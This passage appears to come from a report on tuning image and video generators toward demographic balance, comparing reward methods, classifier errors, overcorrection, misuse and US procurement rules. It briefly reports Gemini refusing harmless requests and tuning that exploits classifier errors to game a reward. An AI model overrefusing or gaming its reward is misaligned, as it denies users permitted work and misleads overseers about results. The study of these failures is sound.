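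In a toy experiment with nine categories of points, a fixed reward for one preferred category concentrated the output on that category, while MultiMaxPO, starting from the same skewed mix, spread the output nearly evenly. With MultiMaxPO, the rarest category rose from 1% to 11%, an equal share among nine.

They also compared MultiMaxPO with a count-based reward modelled on Fair-GRPO, using the same prompts, classifier and number of training images for both. Their main results concern race. Their Fairness Score is 1 for an even mix and 0 if only one category appears. For five racial categories on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the score was 0.49 before tuning, 0.56 with the count-based reward and 0.77 with MultiMaxPO, measured with an independent classifier called FairFace.

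They suggest that counting falls short because it assigns each image to one category, which discards partial evidence of a rare category. But two variants that used partial scores did no better than the ordinary count, so this can't be the whole explanation. The count-based reward was also their own adaptation, so the result is weaker evidence about Fair-GRPO with its original classifiers and settings.

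### When other prompts lean the opposite way

The gender results were much weaker. Onoda and colleagues trained on neutral prompts about "a person" and tested on 200 occupations. For two genders, the Fairness Score is 1 minus the absolute value of PBS_G, so it converts directly into the share of the more common gender. The table shows approximate shares, again according to FairFace.

| Generator and training prompts | Untuned | Count-based reward | MultiMaxPO |
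|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, neutral prompts | 59% | 70% | 60% |
| FLUX.1-dev, neutral prompts | 65% | 71% | 65% |
| FLUX.1-dev, other occupations | 65% | 62% | 60% |

With neutral training prompts, neither method improved the balance on occupations, and the count-based reward made it worse on both generators. The reason seems clear for FLUX.1-dev, which showed 91% women on a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65% men on the occupations. The reward therefore pushed it towards men, although the test needed more women. When the researchers trained instead on 1,000 prompts for occupations that were not in the test, both methods reduced the male skew.

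The paper doesn't explain the result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Opposite skews may be responsible there too. Another possible factor is that the program rescales the count-based rewards within each group to a standard spread. With only two genders, this removes most of the information about the size of the imbalance. In a group of 16, the rescaled reward for a woman is about 3.0 higher than for a man when there are 14 men, and still about 2.0 higher when there are nine. The push toward balance therefore hardly weakens near the target, and chance imbalances produce strong pushes in both directions.

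A batch-level reward therefore changes sign at the right point only for the prompts in its training set. Other prompts get whatever shift carries over from those prompts, as baking did when a single push moved both verbs. A developer still has to measure the skew on many kinds of prompt and train on a set that covers them.

### What the balance costs

All these methods need demographic labels for the training images, and most run a classifier throughout tuning. Cai and colleagues built and used RM_W without a classifier, because the prompts that produced their training pairs already specified each person's gender. They still needed one to measure the result, so a batch-level reward mainly increases reliance on the classifier.

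If the classifier is wrong, the reward favors the wrong mix. With the error rates from the earlier example (2% for men and 8% for women), the classifier will report an equal split when the true male share is 46.7%, and tuning will settle near that figure. An error of about three percentage points may not matter much, but classifiers can disagree by more than that. On the same occupation images from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP found an almost exactly even split, while FairFace put the larger gender at about 59%. FairFace skipped about 4% of the images because it found no face in them, but that is too few to account for the whole difference.

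Tuning can also exploit such errors, for instance by giving men long hair, as it could with RM_W. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the training reward with their benchmark score, and both rose together. But the benchmark uses the same classifiers as the reward, so it would not detect tuning that exploits their errors. The gender classifier was 98% accurate on 518 images, which suggests that it is reliable on ordinary images, but it may be less accurate on the images that tuning might produce.

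Onoda and colleagues did better by using two evaluators that played no part in training. Their race results mostly held up under both. As they raised k from 5 to 13, the score from CLIP, which supplied the reward, rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while the FairFace score fell from 0.77 to 0.76, so the extra gain may have been specific to CLIP.

Each attribute also needs its own categories and target. Fair-GRPO balances gender, age and race separately, so it could reach all three targets even if every older person was a man. MultiMaxPO can target combinations, but five racial categories and two genders already make ten combinations. It also needs more than k images per prompt, and the researchers set k to the number of categories. Methods that reward sampled images also struggle with very rare groups. If six in 100 images show a woman, about 29% of 20-image batches contain no woman to reward. These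 methods can't start if the generator never produces a woman, and SDXL produced almost none for engineers. Methods that follow the gradient through the image, such as the distributional alignment loss and the tuning used with RM_W, may avoid this problem because they can push a man's face directly towards a woman's.

The cost in image quality seems small so far:

- With Fair-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average aesthetic score slipped from 5.79 to 5.76, and its match with the prompt improved slightly. A measure of realism also improved, but it compares the images with a demographically varied set of real faces, so greater variety alone could raise it.
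- With MultiMaxPO, quality scores stayed level or rose slightly. The tuned generator also did not add people to scenes that weren't supposed to contain any.
- With PopAlign, human raters found the images fairer and about equal in quality. A stronger KL penalty preserved quality better but left more of the skew, and Li, Singh and Grover acknowledge a general trade-off between the two.

A MultiMaxPO run took about 19 to 23 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is modest for a company. The tuned generator works as before, so using it takes no extra computing. Training a video generator would take more, since the program would have to generate a group of clips for each prompt at every step.

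### No direct comparison with RM_W

None of these studies compares a batch-level reward with a counter-biased reward model trained on preference pairs, and Cai and colleagues tested no batch-level reward. The closest evidence comes from the comparison of R_shift with R_balance and the toy experiment by Onoda and colleagues. Both support the prediction that rewarding a fixed preference overshoots the target, while rewarding balance does not. Neither shows how a batch-level reward would have compared with RM_W on a video generator after 200 steps, when training with RM_W had not yet produced an equal split.

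A fair test would tune VCM-VC2 both ways from the same starting point, with the same prompts, and measure the male share after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps. The existing tuning code needs gradients and a count has none, so the batch-level reward would have to use the classifier's probabilities, as Shen and colleagues did. The test should include verbs left out of training, a second classifier that played no part in the reward, and a human check of the people that classifier labels as women. If RM_W kept lowering the male share past 50% while the batch-level reward levelled off, the main advantage of the simpler fixed preference would be that it needs no classifier during tuning.

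## What can go wrong once a target group is chosen

A generator can reach its target share of women and still show women where the prompt rules them out, leave out an ethnic group, or have a preference its users don't know about. Some of these failures have occurred in products or experiments, mostly with methods other than reward models, while others are so far only hypothetical.

### Prompts that already settle who should appear

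The best-known overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot. Google launched a feature for making images of people in February 2024 and paused it within about three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) is Google's own account of the episode, written by a senior vice president. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range is wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan doesn't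 explain how the tuning was done, and nothing in his account suggests a reward model that favoured one group. The episode therefore shows that a demographic correction can affect prompts where it doesn't belong, but not how often a counter-biased reward model would cause this.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much historical accuracy image generators lose when a phrase is added to the prompt to correct bias. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events, used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders were involved, and asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the groups. In the gender examples, DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out each gender 78% of the time. When the prompt added that anyone could hold the role irrespective of gender, this fell to 70%, and about one more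 picture in every three showed both men and women. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

The paper's headline figure, a 182% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, overstates how general the effect is. It matches the average of four relative changes for DALL-E 3 alone, and the two gender changes dominate it because they start from a very low figure. One of those two also rests on a row of results identical to a Stable Diffusion row in all four numbers, which is probably a copying error. (The 70% above comes from the other phrase.)

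*FairImagen* (2025) reports a similar failure of its own debiasing method. For roles historically tied to one gender, such as blacksmith, most of the tested models still showed mainly men, but FairImagen and a rival method added women, contrary to the historical facts. A few women worked as blacksmiths, so showing one occasionally is a much milder error than showing a female pope.

Evidence of overcorrection in newer products is limited. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) collects several complaints, including one from September 2025 by an Adobe Firefly user who reported unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. This single report doesn't establish the cause.

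Overcorrection has not yet been shown in counter-biased reward models, but there is a strong argument for expecting it, because the man-woman pairs used to train RM_W contained nothing that would teach it to make exceptions. The test prompts used by Cai and colleagues describe everyday activities, so they could not reveal a problem with images of popes or Vikings.

### Whether "a man" still produces a man

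A user who asks for a man baking cookies should get a man, whatever reward the developer used. Cai and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their video prompts names a gender.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes a suitable test for image generators. The generator produces ten pictures for each prompt, such as "a photo of a man who works as a carpenter", and a vision-language model labels the person's gender. The mismatch rate is the share of pictures that show the wrong gender. The paper also reports the absolute difference between the rates for male and female prompts, since an average could hide a one-sided failure. If 9% of pictures for "man" prompts and 1% for "woman" prompts show the wrong gender, the average is only 5%. For a generator tuned against RM_W, an auditor should report both rates, because the absolute difference doesn't show which gender's prompts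 fail more often.

The likely size of the problem depends on how well the generator followed such prompts before tuning. On prompts that left gender open, RM_W divided the ratio of men to women by about 4.9. Suppose the same push carried over in full to prompts that say "man":

| Wrong gender before tuning | After a push as strong as RM_W's | After a push strong enough for an equal split on open prompts |
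|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 33% |

A generator that rarely made this mistake would still rarely make it, but an unreliable one could become much worse. The test also needs a fair number of clips, because even if 300 clips contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%.

Results from other corrections are encouraging. PopAlign barely affected prompts that named a gender. *LightFair* (2025), which corrects the text encoder, compared pictures made from the same noise before and after the correction and found them almost identical on general prompts, such as a warrior girl riding a tiger and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. However, these are selected examples and don't give an error rate.

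A developer should also test prompts that imply a gender without naming one, such as "a king", "a nun" or "Abraham Lincoln". A generator could learn to show a man when the prompt contains the word "man" and still make the kind of mistake that Gemini made.

Even when the gender is right, tuning could change how the generator portrays the person, which the mismatch rate would not detect. *Strike a POSE* (2026) generates a man and a woman in the same occupation from the same starting noise, so only the gender word can cause a difference between the two pictures. Generating such pairs before and after tuning would show, for example, whether tuning with RM_W makes the generator add make-up to a carpenter whom the user described only as a woman.

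### Reversing the labels

Cai and colleagues warn that people could use controllable preference tuning to exclude groups deliberately, enforce homogeneity or generate propaganda for exclusionary worldviews. They showed that such exclusion is technically possible for gender by swapping the labels to produce RM_M, which left women in only about one clip in 48. They give no example of anyone using the method this way outside a laboratory.

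Many people could attempt the method, since it needs no annotators and little tuning. Someone could probably use it against an ethnic group by naming ethnicities instead of genders, though Cai and colleagues did not try this.

Counter-biased reward models are more dangerous when used by someone who controls a generator for other people than by a propagandist who makes their own clips, because the propagandist can already type "a man" or "a white family". A government or a supplier of school software could tune a generator so that prompts for "a judge" or "a citizen" almost always show the favoured group. Users would then produce exclusionary pictures without asking for them. With enough tuning, the generator might even ignore requests for the excluded group, so the mismatch test is useful against misuse as well as overcorrection.

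Keeping the method secret would offer little protection. Tuning against HPSv2.0 accidentally made the generator's output more male. Anyone with a generator's weights and some skill at tuning could do much the same on purpose, and the original developer could not stop them.

### Groups outside the target

A gender correction can leave an ethnic group almost absent or worsen its representation. Tuning against HPSv2.1 had this side effect, as described earlier. The risk remains unmeasured for a deliberately counter-biased model such as RM_W.

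A rough calculation for Black women illustrates what is at stake. In the untuned generator's clips of "a person", about one in 84 shows a Black person. When the prompt asks for a Black person, about 11% of the clips show a woman, or 30% after tuning against RM_W. Applying those figures to the open prompts gives the following:

| | Clips needed, on average, to see one Black woman |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | about 750 |
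| After RM_W, if the ethnic mix stays the same | about 275 |
| After RM_W, if Black people become half as common | about 550 |
| After RM_W, if Black people disappear, as with HPSv2.1 | none would appear |

Black women would still be extremely rare even in the best of these three cases. A report that gave only the overall share of women would show the same large improvement in all of them.

Changes in gender mix can also differ between ethnic groups. When other researchers made T2V-Turbo-V1 from VideoCrafter-2, the share of women roughly halved for prompts about Black people (from 19% to 10%) and White people (from 13% to 6%), but hardly changed for Middle Eastern people. Cai and colleagues describe such results as a reallocation of bias across groups. T2V-Turbo-V1 wasn't an attempt to correct gender skew, but such an attempt could have the same effect.

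### A preference with no written rule

People can find and argue about a written instruction. According to Popular AI, Derek Leben extracted OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4 in December 2023. They told the model to specify gender and ancestry when describing people for an image, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later. OpenAI also lets developers using its Responses API see how the system rewrote an image prompt.

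Outsiders can't read a preference stored in the generator's weights as they could a written instruction. They can count the men and women in its output, but the count doesn't reveal the cause. Tuning with RM_W and tuning with HPSv2.1 produced similar shares of men, so an auditor with only the clips could not tell which developer had set out to change the gender mix. To remove the preference, a developer has to retrain the generator or return to an earlier copy, which may also lose improvements in picture quality.

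Cai and colleagues worry that smoother clips make a skew harder to notice, and that concern applies here too, though they did not test it on viewers. The contrast with written instructions is also limited, because OpenAI's rule was hidden from ordinary users until somebody extracted it. The generator's original skew was already hidden in its weights, and counter-biased tuning adds a second hidden preference.

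Developers can correct the output without changing the generator's weights. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a small separate network to find directions in a model's internal features that are linked to gender for each profession, then steers along those directions during image generation. A developer could turn the steering off for one request or record when it was on, neither of which is possible with a preference trained into the weights. Standard scores for image quality and prompt match stayed about the same, but the method so far covers only men and women.

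### Rules for selling to the US government

In the United States, a developer who sets a demographic target may also have to justify it to government buyers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in that category. As one example, it cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images.

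A federal order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. The order does not restrict what developers sell to private customers.

The main example in the 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" concerns images, but the order's requirements cover only models that answer in natural language. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, partly closes this gap. It requires agencies to decide whether to apply the contract requirements to other kinds of model. When agencies buy image or multimodal generators, they must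 use the memo's guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request.

| Rule | Position of image and video generators | Main demands on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Not covered directly | No intentional ideological judgments, unless prompted or readily accessible to users |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 (lapses after two years unless renewed) | Each agency decides | A use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides and a feedback channel; agencies may also ask for bias tests and details of training |
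| General Services Administration clause, effective October 2026 | Covered if language-model functions are a material feature | Reasonable efforts towards factual and objective answers; notice of changes that materially increase bias |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, changed the wording of its AI contract clause several times. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft asked for "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and that the June draft dropped this qualifier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts". The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological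 content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots and similar products in which a language model is a material feature, and formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it called compliance mandatory in an October memo and supplied model contract language.

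For a developer with a target share, at least four points are unclear:

- **Chatbots that make pictures.** A chatbot is a language model, but the order doesn't settle whether the neutrality principle also covers the images it produces.
- **What counts as ideological.** An official could treat an equal split as manipulation of sexual representation. A target based on labour statistics may be easier to defend as accuracy, though the order doesn't address either.
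- **Intent.** The neutrality rule for developers concerns intentional judgments. It could therefore count against RM_W but not against HPSv2.1, although both moved the generator by a similar amount.
- **What counts as more bias.** A move from 90% to 65% men reduces bias if the target is an equal split, but increases it if the target is the original mix or an occupation that is 97% male.

Under the order, the budget office must let developers comply by disclosing any ideological judgments in system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and must avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A reward preference has no system prompt to disclose, so the developer would need a clear specification and good audits. Publishing the target and letting users override it would also support a claim that the preference is "readily accessible", but nobody can be sure this would satisfy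 an agency.

### Safeguards and their limits

The developer should first publish the target as a number, with the prompts it covers and the exceptions, because a general aim is too vague. Popular AI notes that OpenAI announced in 2022 that it wanted DALL-E 2 to reflect the diversity of the world's population, whereas the instructions extracted from a later product in 2023 gave different ancestries equal probability. These two targets would produce very different pictures, yet both could be called "diverse". Even a precise target shows only what the developer intended, so users also need evidence of the result.

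An audit from before and after tuning can supply that evidence if it covers more than the overall share:

| Prompts | What to report | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gender left open, in several wordings | Share of men for each activity | Under-correction or reversal |
| "A man" and "a woman" | Mismatch rate for each | Ignored instructions |
| Historical settings and named people | Share showing the wrong gender or ethnicity | Overcorrection |
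| "A person", with no ethnicity | Number of people from each ethnic group | Loss of a group outside the target |
| Man-woman pairs from the same noise | Clothing, age, pose and framing | New stereotypes |

The developer usually chooses the test prompts and could tune the generator until it passes them. Hickok (2026) similarly criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for providing little scrutiny of existing contracts. Independent auditors with unpublished prompts would help, but they need access to both versions of the generator.

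Keeping an untuned version lets the developer compare the model before and after tuning, and gives them something to return to. A second copy, tuned in the same way but without the gender reward, would be even more useful because it would separate the effect of the gender preference from that of quality tuning. It would also let people opt out of the preference without accepting worse pictures. However, maintaining two versions costs money, and the one without the gender reward may still show 90% men. If the developer releases the weights publicly, other companies can distribute only the version with the gender reward, without explaining how it was tuned.

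A program can also look up the historical context before it makes a picture. Wan and colleagues retrieved facts from Wikipedia about who took part in an event and added them to the prompt. DALL-E 3's gender accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, which is about what it was without the diversity phrase. This would work for a generator tuned against RM_W only if it still followed explicit descriptions. The method also depends on its sources, which may leave out women who were there.

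Cai and colleagues recommend consulting affected groups, which can reveal problems a developer would not think to measure. The people consulted should see the audit and a random sample of clips, because a proposal for "50% women" doesn't show how the generator portrays those women or which ethnic groups drop out of its output. They may still disagree, and the developer could invite only groups that are likely to approve. Publishing the objections along with the decision would make such selection harder to hide.

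### The consequences of leaving the default alone

A developer who releases the generator without a correction because of these risks is still making a choice about who appears, and millions of users may see the results. Cai and colleagues argue that polished but skewed videos can gradually make stereotypes seem normal. The image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues gives this some support, although it did not test generated video.

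An uncorrected generator can get history wrong too. In tests by Wan and colleagues, when the prompt had no diversity phrase, DALL-E 3 was wrong 22% of the time about whether a given gender belonged in the picture and 35% of the time about whether a given racial group did. Some of these errors may come from the program that labelled the faces, but the uncorrected pictures were not a reliable record of who took part in the events.

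Public complaints probably make overcorrection look more common, compared with the original skew, than it is. A single picture of a Black Nazi soldier is obviously wrong, but a single clip of a man baking cookies looks fine, and few users will count enough clips to notice the skew. A company that responds only to complaints may therefore fix overcorrections quickly and leave a 90% male default in place for years.

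None of this proves that a particular correction is better than the default. A developer who knows the default's faults but hasn't tested the correction could easily make things worse, and many people will hold the developer more responsible for a preference added on purpose than for the default. The fairest way to compare the two versions is to run the same audit on both. If tuning lowers the share of men from 90% to 55% but raises the error rate on prompts for "a man" from 1% to 7%, the developer can decide whether the improvement is worth the errors, or tune less and measure again.
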